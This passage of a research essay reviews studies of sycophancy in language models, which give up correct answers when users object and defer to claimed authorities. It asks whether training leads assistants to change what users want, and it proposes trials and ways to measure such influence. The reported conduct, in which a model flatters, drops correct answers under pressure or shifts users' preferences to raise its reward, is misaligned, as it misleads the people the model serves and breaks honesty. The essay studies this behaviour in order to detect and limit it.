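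These measurements don't explain the results from Gupta and colleagues. Both teams counted flips in the same versions of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo, but Gupta and colleagues found far fewer in most base models than in post-trained ones. The reason is unclear, but their count includes only questions that a model first answered correctly, so a base model that struggled with their prompts would have had few chances to flip.

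### Claims in the prompt

In experiments by Yao and colleagues, every base model shifted toward the option that a claim named. The researchers tried 40 kinds of sentence, varying who made the claim, how reliable that person was and how strongly they put it. They then made ten comparisons, such as whether a professor's statement moved the model more than that of a stranger who is usually wrong, and whether the user's insistence moved it more than a hesitant guess. Across five model lineages and four sets of questions, the same sentence had the stronger effect on both the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases.

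Post-training mostly kept the ranking of sources from pre-training but often widened the differences between their effects. In the base models, a professor's statement or the user's opinion had an effect about one logit greater than merely mentioning an option. This difference grew to two to four logits in the released versions of OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but hardly changed in the Llama models.

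Much of the total push came from the mention of an option rather than from deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" endorses nothing, but it produced between half and all of the push of a professor's statement. In base models, a claim by the unreliable stranger had about the same effect as this bare mention. The best estimate of how much a base model defers to the user is therefore the extra logit, which multiplies the odds of an option by about 2.7 but would rarely overturn a firmly held answer.

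Predicting text could teach a model to defer to the user without any reward for pleasing people. In most writing, B probably follows "I think the answer is B" more often than C does, and a professor's claim is more likely to be right than a stranger's. A model that learned these patterns would treat a claim as evidence about what comes next.

### Objections in conversation

The results changed when the user objected after the model had answered. Yao and colleagues first tried the objection "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and suggests no other answer. To compare models fairly, they divided the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by the size of the gap.

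The base models mostly kept their answers. With answers grouped into fifths by firmness, they abandoned at most 20% of each fifth, except for Qwen2.5 in its two least firm fifths. They abandoned almost none of their firmest answers. The released models abandoned more than half of their least firm answers and between 6% and 52% of their firmest. At equal firmness, every post-trained model abandoned its answers more often than its base model did.

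Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When "I think the answer is X" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12% to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly, compared with 61% to 100% when the user sent it as a reply. OLMo-2 changed all of its firmest answers when tested after each stage of post-training. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model weighing evidence should be less likely to change an answer when it is more certain.

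However, the paper's conclusion that the rate of giving way is unrelated to firmness is too strong. After a bare objection, every post-trained model gave way less often on firmer answers. When the user named an alternative, firmness still reduced the rate in Qwen2.5's released model, which switched on only about a quarter of its firmest answers.

Preference training didn't consistently increase deference. In the Tülu-3 lineage, the model was most likely to abandon its answer after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training with DPO then reduced this tendency. In OLMo-2, the tendency grew at every stage. Shapira and colleagues proved that a reward favouring agreement can amplify deference, but imitating example answers seems to be enough to start it.

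The comparison includes only three base models. Yao and colleagues had to leave out OLMo-2's because it stopped answering with a letter once the user objected. The base models were also less steadfast on a set of two-option questions.

### Evidence that base models also give way

Huang and Cai reached a different conclusion after testing 741 checkpoints from 30 lineages. One of their 240 moral questions concerns someone who put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. They wrote the model's first verdict themselves, either "wrong" or "acceptable", and then had the user state the opposite opinion. From the rate at which the model then changed its verdict, they subtracted the rate at which it did so after a neutral remark, since models often change their answers without any pressure.

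In most lineages, models deferred to the user before post-training. K2-Horizon did so from its first available checkpoint. In OLMo-3, the extra rate of changed verdicts rose from 24 to 59 percentage points within 2,000 training steps, when its developers added data that included instructions. Apertus mostly did not defer until supervised fine-tuning, which raised the rate from 10 points to 27. Between the base model and the released one, the rate typically changed by 11 points, either up or down.

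Yao and colleagues challenged answers that the model had chosen and got right, while Huang and Cai often made the model defend a verdict it might never have chosen. Huang and Cai's moral questions also had only two possible verdicts, so even a bare objection to one implied the other. This may be why Yao and colleagues saw base models behave differently on two-option questions. The most cautious reading is that post-training makes models much more likely to drop their own correct answers after a bare objection, but that base models can also yield when the objection implies a particular alternative or when the answer was not their own.

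In Yang and colleagues' test of maths and medical questions, the three base models also gave up correct answers at high rates, between 59% and 78%. The simulated users added justifications and citations to their objections, which might persuade a model that weighs evidence. The base models also produced more malformed replies, and the model grading them may have misjudged some.

Across three tests and three models, Yang and colleagues found that preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. By the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the models were already about as sycophantic on average as the finished versions. The researchers suggest that SFT matters more partly because it uses 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. The datasets that most strongly activated an internal pattern linked to sycophancy were also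 SFT datasets.

The amount of such data poorly predicts its effect. Preference training teaches a model through the difference between two answers, and in all three models the preferred answers activated the sycophancy pattern more than the rejected ones did. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 examples picked out by a similar internal test, which worked for other behaviours but had little effect on sycophancy. A model may therefore learn flattery from examples other than the ones that look most flattering.

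Ratings could also influence a model before its own preference training begins. Yang and colleagues note that other AI models wrote much of the SFT data, and those models had already been through preference training. If a model trained on human approval writes flattering example answers, the next model can learn to flatter by imitating them. The flattery would then appear at SFT even though people's ratings had helped to cause it.

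### Different weaknesses from the same base model

Average rates can hide what post-training changes. Huang and Cai compared models that different developers had trained from the same base. When the user contradicted the model's verdict on whether giving peanuts to an allergic friend was acceptable, the chance that Hermes-3 changed its verdict rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own model, built on the same Llama-3.1 base, it rose only from 49% to 60%.

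For the 70-billion-parameter Tülu-3, the researchers listed the 20% of questions on which user pressure changed the most verdicts. A list made from its DPO checkpoint predicted the finished model's list with 90% accuracy. A list from another model with the same base was 50% accurate, compared with 20% for random guessing. Post-training therefore seems to do much to determine which questions a model gives way on, even when it barely changes how often the model gives way.

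This supports the design explanation, since the models have the same network architecture and base model. But Huang and Cai did not repeat the same training. Two models trained the same way might also get different questions wrong under pressure, so some of the contrast might be due to chance rather than the developer's choices.

### Network structure and training data

Because deference appears in base models, post-training is not its only source. But it may not be inherent in the network. All the models that Yao and colleagues tested are transformers trained largely on human text, so either the architecture or the text could be responsible.

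A transformer can draw directly on earlier words through components called attention heads, which could make it easy to repeat an option that someone has just mentioned. But people often agree with one another and defer to experts in what they write, so any network that learned to predict their text might learn to do the same. Under either explanation, we would expect transformers trained on human text to defer.

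Genadi and colleagues found attention heads that respond strongly to a user's expressions of doubt. Adjusting a small number of heads reduced the share of correct answers that Llama-3.2 abandoned from 51.7% to 25.0%, but in Gemma-3 the share fell only from 40.7% to 34.4%. This helps locate the behaviour within a transformer, but another type of network might learn it using different parts.

One way to separate the two causes would be to train a transformer and a different kind of network on the same text, then compare how often they defer. No published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Sycophantic Anchors* (2026), which includes a hybrid of a transformer and Mamba, a design that carries a running summary of the text forward. A test that detected signs of sycophancy inside an ordinary transformer did not detect them in the hybrid's transformer part, perhaps because the Mamba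 part stored the information. But the models were trained on different data, and the test examined where the information was stored, not how often the models deferred.

*Understanding and Enhancing Mamba-Transformer Hybrids for Memory Recall and Language Modeling* (2025) tested several designs with 430 million parameters and found that hybrids recalled earlier text better than the simpler designs. A model has to use earlier text to defer to it, so these designs might also differ in deference, but the paper compared only recall and reasoning.

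Some indirect evidence points to the training data. OLMo-3 became much more likely to drop its verdict soon after its developers changed the data but not the network. Qwen's developers had used post-trained models to filter its pre-training text and write some of it, and Gupta and colleagues suggest that this may explain why its base model followed cues so often. But Apertus remained fairly steadfast until SFT, even though its pre-training data also included instructions. None of these cases isolates the cause, because developers change several things at once.

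If the training text causes deference, a developer could in principle reduce it by choosing different text, so deference would be a design choice even though it appears in pre-training. Reversing that choice would be much more expensive than changing a reward, because the developer would have to repeat some or all of pre-training.

The results are also limited to factual questions with single-letter answers. Yao and colleagues did not test long replies or models that reason before answering. Their results for claims in the prompt held in models of up to 72 billion parameters, but their main experiments, including those on conversation, used models about a tenth of that size.

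### From a deferential model to a changed user

Deference moves the model toward the user, whereas preference capture requires the model to change what the user wants. None of these stage-by-stage studies included people whose preferences could change. A chatbot that agrees with everyone is also unlikely to give all its users the same new taste, because its answers don't consistently favor any one taste.

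Deference could more plausibly keep people's preferences from changing. Suppose Daniel tells a chatbot that he would rather stay in his office job than retrain as a nurse. The chatbot mentions that he has often said he misses working with people, but when he objects, it immediately agrees that the office suits him better. If the conversation would otherwise have led him to reconsider, the chatbot's deference helped entrench his preference. But Daniel might have dismissed the point anyway, or talked it over with his sister that evening. Measuring how often the chatbot defers can't distinguish these cases.

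Yang and colleagues cite experiments that come closer to measuring the effect on users. In these experiments, sycophantic models misled novices solving problems, and made people overconfident and their attitudes more extreme. These effects, like the reduced willingness to apologize that Cheng and colleagues found, are changes in judgments, attitudes and intentions. They may lead to lasting changes in what people want, but a study would have to follow the same people for long enough to find out.

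The source of the deference also affects whether such a change would count as capture. Pre-training rewards a model for predicting text that already exists, so Daniel staying in his job does not increase its reward. Any deference that comes from pre-training is a by-product of prediction. The change would serve the system's objective only if later training or the product gave it a different objective, for example by rewarding the chatbot whenever Daniel comes back to be told that he was right.

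## Experiments that would separate the explanations

Studies of deference test models but don't follow users, and most trials with people compare versions of a product without changing the reward it is trained on. Separating the explanations requires varying one possible cause at a time and then measuring what people want, as the four experiments below do. All four could use an assistant that suggests how to spend a free evening, because tastes in leisure can change within months and a change in how much someone likes board games, for example, does little harm.

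### Comparing different networks

In the network comparison, researchers train a transformer and another kind of network, such as a Mamba model, on the same text in the same order. They give both the same post-training, with the same example answers and reward, and randomly assign people to use one or the other. If the network's structure causes capture, the two groups should end up with different preferences.

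A transformer and a network with a different architecture rarely predict text equally well, even when they have the same number of parameters. If users' wants changed more with the transformer, the cause might be its better predictions rather than its architecture. Researchers should therefore train each network at several sizes and compare versions with the same prediction error.

Researchers should also vary the text the models are trained on. One version could include ordinary human conversation, and another could leave out exchanges in which people give way to each other. If deference depends on the training text and not on the kind of network, the text is the more likely cause. This part doesn't need participants, so they can run it first on models with about a billion parameters and test only the most informative versions on people.

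### Crossing model size with the feedback signal

The size-and-signal experiment trains a small and a large model from the same family separately on two kinds of user feedback. In the first, users rate a suggestion as soon as they see it. In the second, they read a short independent review of the suggestion before rating it. In both cases users rate a single suggestion, so the horizon and the source of the ratings stay the same.

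A reward from outside experts would be a poor second signal, because a model trained on it would no longer learn from the people it influences. Defenders of the inherence explanation could then say that the model's good behaviour is irrelevant to their claim.

The people who rate answers for training should be different from those who later use the finished models. Otherwise, researchers couldn't tell whether a model has learned to change people or has learned about these particular people. They also need to control how strongly training favours reward, because the same reward can have very different effects at different strengths. One way is to stop training each model once its answers differ by a set amount from those it gave before this training.

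The *Levers* experiments on open models are a partial template for this design, but the researchers told those models to persuade people. This experiment would not include that instruction, so it would show whether models learn to influence people because doing so raises their reward.

### A trial that lasts for months

The long trial randomly assigns people to one of three groups for six months. The first group uses an assistant trained to get a good rating for its current answer, the second uses one trained to raise total ratings over the following four weeks, and the third has no AI assistant. Before the trial, researchers can use unit tests like those of Krueger and colleagues to check that the short-horizon training doesn't reveal longer-term incentives.

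*AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, by Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), shows that a study like this can measure preferences directly. In one part, 981 people talked to an AI for about five minutes a day for 28 days. Their preferences about whom to discuss personal issues with shifted away from humans and toward AI, but only when the conversations turned personal.

All of those participants used AI, so the long trial needs a group that doesn't. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that an earlier ChatGPT study had no control group, so its researchers couldn't tell whether changes in loneliness and socializing came from the chatbot or from trends in the wider population.

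Keeping people away from AI for six months is hard. In another trial described in the same paper, researchers told the comparison group to use the internet and AI as they normally would. That instruction is easier to follow, but the trial then measures the effect of adding one product to ordinary life rather than the effect of using AI compared with using none. A large enough trial could include both comparison groups.

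After six months, the researchers tell a randomly chosen half of each assistant group to stop using the assistant and let the other half continue. Everyone answers the same questions at six, nine and twelve months. If people who stopped still differ from the no-AI group at twelve months, the change has lasted. If they have returned to the no-AI group's average while those who continued have not, the effect depends on recent use.

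### A yoked control

A system that adapts to a user also exposes her to particular suggestions, and either the adaptation or the exposure could change her. Researchers can separate the two with a yoked control, which pairs people. Suppose an activity feed learns from Ana's clicks, and Ben sees the same suggestions in the same order, whatever he clicks on. If Ana's tastes move further than Ben's toward those that raise the feed's reward, adaptation has had an effect beyond that of exposure.

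Ben may find suggestions adapted to Ana dull and stop looking at them, which would also reduce his exposure. Paying both to view the same number of suggestions would help. So would pairing people with similar tastes, but suggestions adapted to Ana would then suit Ben almost as well, making any effect of adaptation harder to detect. Researchers could include both similar and dissimilar pairs to see how much similarity affects the results.

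The method works less well for a chatbot, because replies written for Ana would make no sense in Ben's conversation. Instead, Ben could talk to a copy of the chatbot that has the settings it learned from Ana but not her private details. Ana and Ben would then have similar but not identical conversations.

In two other experiments by Shi and colleagues, people chose whether to discuss an emotional experience with a human or an AI, and the researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for five minutes. AI support got better ratings than human support only from people who had chosen AI. Yet talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it next time, whether or not they had wanted it at first. This suggests that using a product can shift people's preferences toward it even when they didn't ask for it. But some participants may only have learned that AI was better at this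 than they had thought, which would be a change in belief rather than preference.

### What each explanation predicts

| Experiment | If capture is inherent | If capture grows with scale | If capture comes from design choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network comparison | Different amounts of capture if the network's structure is responsible; capture with both networks if the learning set-up or deployment loop is | Similar capture once the networks predict text equally well, and more at larger sizes | Similar capture with both networks, which changes when the post-training changes |
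| Size and signal | Capture in all four groups | More capture with the large model under the same signal | Much less capture under one signal at the same size |
| Long trial | Lasting capture with both assistants, compared with no AI | No prediction about the horizon; more lasting capture if the trial is repeated with a larger model | Capture with one horizon but little or none with the other |
| Yoked control | If the deployment loop is responsible, more capture in people the system adapts to, under every useful way of adapting | A wider gap between the paired groups with a larger model | A gap that disappears when the developer changes how the system adapts |

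The inherence and design explanations can both predict that Ana changes more than Ben, so the yoked control needs an extra group to distinguish them. This group would use a feed that adapts by a different rule, such as including unfamiliar activities.

In the size-and-signal experiment, the two causes might also interact, as in the earlier example of four assistants. If so, the strength of that interaction would be the most useful result.

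### How many people the experiments need

The number of participants depends on the smallest effect that researchers want to detect. For a comparison of two equal groups, the standard formula is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × SD² / D²

Here n is the number of people in each group, SD is the standard deviation of their answers, and D is the difference to detect. The 1.96 comes from a 5% significance test, which gives a false alarm 5% of the time when there is no effect. The 0.84 comes from requiring 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size D if it exists.

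Suppose people rate their interest in an activity from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Detecting a 1-point difference takes 2 × 7.84 × 625, or about 9,800 people per group. Researchers should check the assumed standard deviation against published data or a pilot study. If it were 30, they would need about 14,100 people per group.

The size-and-signal experiment needs more people because it tests an interaction, which is the signal's effect with the large model minus its effect with the small one. This difference combines four averages instead of two, which doubles the variance, so the 2 in the formula becomes a 4.

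| Effect to detect | People per group, comparing two groups | People per group, testing an interaction | Total for the interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,800 | 19,600 | 78,400 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 4,900 | 19,600 |
| 5 points | 392 | 784 | 3,136 |

The *Levers* experiments had almost 77,000 participants, so recruiting 78,400 people for a single conversation is possible. Keeping them for six months would be much harder. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), participants earned a $10 bonus for completing 12 sessions over three weeks. At $10 each, the bonuses alone for 78,400 people would cost $784,000.

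Measuring preferences before the experiment reduces the number of participants needed. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the sample needed to detect the 1-point interaction by almost half, to about 40,000.

People who ignore their instructions shrink the measured difference between the groups. Suppose 30% of the no-AI group use a chatbot anyway and 10% of the assistant group never open theirs. If the chatbot has the same effect on everyone who uses it, a true effect of 1 point appears as a difference of only 0.6 points. Detecting that smaller difference takes about 27,200 people per group instead of 9,800.

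Researchers need to train several models for each of the four groups, because two models trained in the same way can turn out differently by chance. Adding participants doesn't average out these differences, since everyone who uses a given model is affected by its quirks. If chance moves a model's average effect by a standard deviation of 1 point, and each group has only one model, the interaction will have a standard error of at least 2 points, even with a million participants. Researchers also need a pilot to measure how much the training runs vary.

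### Measuring preferences outside the product

Because clicks depend on what the assistant offers, a separate research team could instead give every participant the same choice, such as between £20 vouchers for a climbing session, a board game and cinema tickets. The choice has real consequences, and the assistant plays no part in it. Kanwal and Tran similarly suggest that researchers who can't observe preferences directly compare how people choose in a fixed situation.

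To separate changed preferences from changed beliefs, the team could give everyone the same information about prices, travel times and what each activity involves. If the groups then make the same choices, they probably differed in their beliefs rather than their preferences.

One voucher can't measure everything a person wants. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments and abstract values. A person may want to watch television tonight but also want to be someone who sees her friends more. Researchers could ask her to choose an activity for this evening, then one for an evening next month, and then ask which kind of evening she would like to have more often in five years.

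The questions should have the same wording each time. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, participants answered about AI chatbots in general in the first survey, but about their own chatbot in the weekly surveys. These questions measured different things, so the researchers couldn't use the first answer to adjust the later ones.

Asking about preferences can also change them. Kanwal and Tran review evidence that people often form a preference when asked for one, and that their answers depend on whether they choose, rate or set a price. Researchers could check for this by surveying some randomly chosen participants only at the end. If their answers differ from those of people surveyed every month, the monthly surveys had an effect.

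### Estimating the baseline and the direction of change

The no-AI group gives the trial a baseline for detecting entrenchment like Maya's as well as visible changes. But this baseline is an average, so it doesn't show what any particular user would have wanted. If an assistant moved half its users up by 10 points and the other half down by 10, its average effect would be zero. Researchers should therefore also compare the spread of opinions in each group and the number of people who changed their minds.

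Preference capture also requires a change that suits the system's objective, so researchers need to predict before the trial which changes would suit it. They could use a separate group of users to estimate how much reward the assistant gets from people with different tastes. If fans of television give more positive ratings than fans of hiking, a shift from hiking to television suits the objective. Registering the prediction would stop researchers from searching through dozens of tastes and labelling any change they find as capture.

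### Testing whether people endorse the change

People's judgments of a change in their preferences are unreliable both before and after it, so a good trial would ask them at both times. At the start, participants say which changes they would welcome. At the end, they learn how their own preferences and those of the no-AI group changed, and what the assistant's training rewarded. They then say whether they want to keep the change.

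Franklin and colleagues point out that people can welcome a new taste but object to how they acquired it. Researchers should therefore ask users separately about their new taste and how it changed. Combining the answers into one approval score would hide any difference between them.

Researchers could also ask people in the no-AI group who started with similar tastes whether they would accept the same change. The assistant hasn't influenced these people, but they also haven't experienced the new taste. If most of them reject a change that is approved of by the users who went through it, the assistant may have caused the approval as well as the change.

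Researchers could gather further evidence by giving participants a real chance to reverse the change. For example, participants could choose between keeping their current assistant and switching to one designed to suggest their former activities. Many may decline to switch only because it takes effort, so the researchers should vary which assistant people get if they do nothing.

### Influence budgets

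Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move a person from the baseline. At each time t, they measure the distance Δ(t) between the preferences expected with the system and those expected under a baseline policy. They then impose two limits:

- The sum of Δ(t) over the whole period must not exceed B, the influence budget.
- Δ(t) must not exceed δ_max at any time.

Suppose an assistant moves someone's interest in television 3 points above the baseline and it stays there for a year. With weekly measurements, this uses 156 points of the budget, while a 10-point shift that disappears after two weeks uses only 20. This budget suits the study of capture because a small lasting change uses more of it than a large temporary one.

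Kanwal and Tran present the second limit as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula restricts the total distance from the baseline. If δ_max is 5 points, an assistant could shift someone by 4.9 points in a day but not by 6 points over ten years. To limit speed, the formula would have to compare each week's distance with the previous week's.

The distance is also measured between expected preferences, so opposite changes can cancel out if a company estimates it from group averages. It also treats welcome and unwelcome changes alike. Kanwal and Tran address this partly by choosing a suitable baseline, such as a human tutor for educational software, and by adding a separate limit on later regret. They acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable for people whose existing preferences involve addiction or violence.

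Another problem is that random errors add up instead of cancelling, because a distance can't be negative. With 9,800 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, two groups with identical preferences would still appear to differ by about 0.28 points in an average week. Over a year, a harmless assistant would seem to use about 15 points of its budget. Any real budget would need to correct for this.

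Kanwal and Tran leave the budget's size, the baseline and the measure of distance for future work, so a regulator could not yet enforce their proposal as a rule. It is still a useful way to report the results of a long trial.

### The preference science proposal

Franklin and colleagues call for a new field, "preference science", in which experiments would treat preference as the main outcome instead of a side effect of behaviour. They suggest changing people's abilities, behaviour or surroundings in controlled ways and measuring how their preferences change. This would correct the main weakness of the existing trials.

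The proposal is less helpful for choosing between explanations. In its framework, behaviour affects preferences, ability and surroundings, and each of them affects behaviour, so almost any result would fit. It also counts some beliefs, such as beliefs about an action's consequences, among the mental processes behind preferences, so researchers who followed it could mistake a new belief for a new want. The experiments above need more specific predictions and separate measures of belief.

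### Closed models and simulated users

Outside researchers can't run the size-and-signal experiment on most commercial models because they can't retrain them and often don't know how the company trained them. Open models give researchers full control but are usually smaller than the leading commercial ones. A company could train the versions itself while an independent team assigns participants, measures their preferences and publishes the results. Shi and colleagues worked with OpenAI, which gave them access to users' conversations, so some cooperation is possible.

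Simulated users are much cheaper than real ones and can't be harmed, but their behavior may just reflect the assumptions that researchers built into the simulation. Before relying on them, researchers should test whether they reproduce known results from people. For example, researchers could simulate the companion chatbot experiment and check whether the simulated users also like the warm versions less over the month while becoming sadder to leave them. A simulation that fails this test could still help find software faults, but it shouldn't replace a trial.

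### The ethics of changing what people want

An experiment that causes preference capture has, by definition, changed people in a way they wouldn't choose on reflection. Asking for consent helps, but telling participants exactly which preference might change could alter the result. Researchers could instead describe the range of possible changes, let people exclude any they would object to, and explain everything at the end.

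Researchers can also reduce the risk to participants by studying minor tastes, stopping the trial if changes exceed a set limit, and helping people reverse any changes they regret. For products already in use, they can randomly remove a feature from some existing users instead of exposing new users to it. Each precaution has a drawback. A taste for board games may be easier to change than a commitment to one's family, so results for one may not apply to the other. People who already use a product may have changed before the study began, and the study could miss those changes.

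Franklin and colleagues argue that companies' experiments on behaviour need ethical and legal protocols even when their purpose is commercial. A company that compares two rewards and keeps the more profitable one may already be changing its users' preferences without measuring them.

### Access to platform data in the European Union

The EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers some access to data from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Marsh and Seiling (2026) explain in *What the X Fine Reveals About Data Access* that Article 40(12) covers publicly visible data, and Article 40(4) lets researchers apply through national regulators for non-public data. The second route has been fully in effect only since October 2025.

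Non-public data would be much more useful here, because companies already run randomized A/B tests. The tests mostly record behaviour, but they could show whether a change to a feed still affects clicks after the company reverses it. *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026) reports on a talk by Katrin Weller of the research institute GESIS, who said that researchers had asked for data on these tests. As of mid-September 2026, regulators had not approved any applications for non-public data. Applicants must work at academic institutions, meet strict security standards, study a "systemic risk" to the EU and apply separately for each platform.

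Most applications end up with the Irish regulator because most of these companies have their European base in Ireland. The law firm Matheson's guide, *Article 40(4) Of The Digital Services Act*, mentions a report that the regulator had rejected one application. The regulator can also withdraw access, which is a risk for a study that needs a year of data.

Even public data has been hard to get. The European Commission fined X €120 million for failings that included accepting only 4.7% of researchers' requests, according to Alvarado Rincón, Ruf and Bering (2026), in *How Researchers Won a Legal Fight to Access X's Data*. In February 2026, a Berlin court ordered X to give one organization access to public data for a study of the Hungarian elections. X later promised free access and faster decisions, and the Commission accepted its plan in July. Samuel (2026), in *X's Data Access Remedies Are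 a Win for Researchers*, warns that the published details are too vague to show whether X will comply.

The Digital Services Act is also starting to cover chatbots. The European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 and gave it until January 2027 to comply (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). But Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the duties, including data access, apply to its search function. Researchers may therefore be unable to use the law to study personal conversations, where the evidence of changing preferences is strongest.

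Researchers who get access must also know which data to ask for. *Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) points out that a platform has many algorithms. YouTube has at least six features that recommend content, including its homepage, autoplay and search. Data from the homepage alone could miss a change caused by autoplay.

Companies must also publish risk assessments and independent audits. *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026) describes a searchable library of these documents. Researchers can use the documents to learn what a company says it checks for, but they can't replace the underlying data. Even with that data, researchers couldn't assign users to different rewards, so the four experiments would still need open models or a willing company.

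### Results that would refute each explanation

A useful system whose long-term users showed no capture compared with the no-AI group would refute the claim that capture is inherent in its class. The two sides should agree beforehand on the class, on a test of usefulness, and on how small a difference counts as none. The experiment must be large enough to show that the difference is that small, because a smaller one could miss a real difference. If the standard deviation is 25 points and the true difference is zero, showing that the difference is less than 1 point in either direction takes about 10,700 people per group. Researchers would also have to rule out large changes in a few people, which an average can hide.

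The scale explanation would fail within the range tested if larger models showed the same or less capture with the same signal and strength of training. Testing models from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters would be more convincing than comparing two neighbouring sizes. If the larger model showed more capture under both signals, that would support the explanation. If it did so under only one, that would support a narrower version in which size matters for some rewards.

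Experiments can't rule out every possible design change, so for a fair test of the design explanation, its defenders would need to name in advance the changes they expect to prevent capture, such as informed ratings, a different horizon or no memory. If capture persisted under each of these changes, that would refute their specific proposals and make the general explanation less plausible.

### Questions that experiments cannot settle

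Experiments can't prove that every usable system captures people, because the next system might not. Experiments on today's models also can't establish what happens with models a thousand times larger, because a trend may continue, level off or reverse outside the tested range. A one-year trial can't rule out a change that takes twenty years, and the product will also change in that time.

Experiments also can't fully determine what people want from what they do. Franklin and colleagues cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that observing someone's choices can't reveal both her preferences and how rational she is without further assumptions about what is reasonable. Someone who watches television every evening may prefer it, or she may prefer hiking and keep failing to go. Asking her helps only if the researchers decide how much weight to give her answer.

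Researchers would face a similar decision even with perfect measurements. If a woman's judgment before a change conflicts with her judgment after it, they must decide which one determines whether the change counts as capture.
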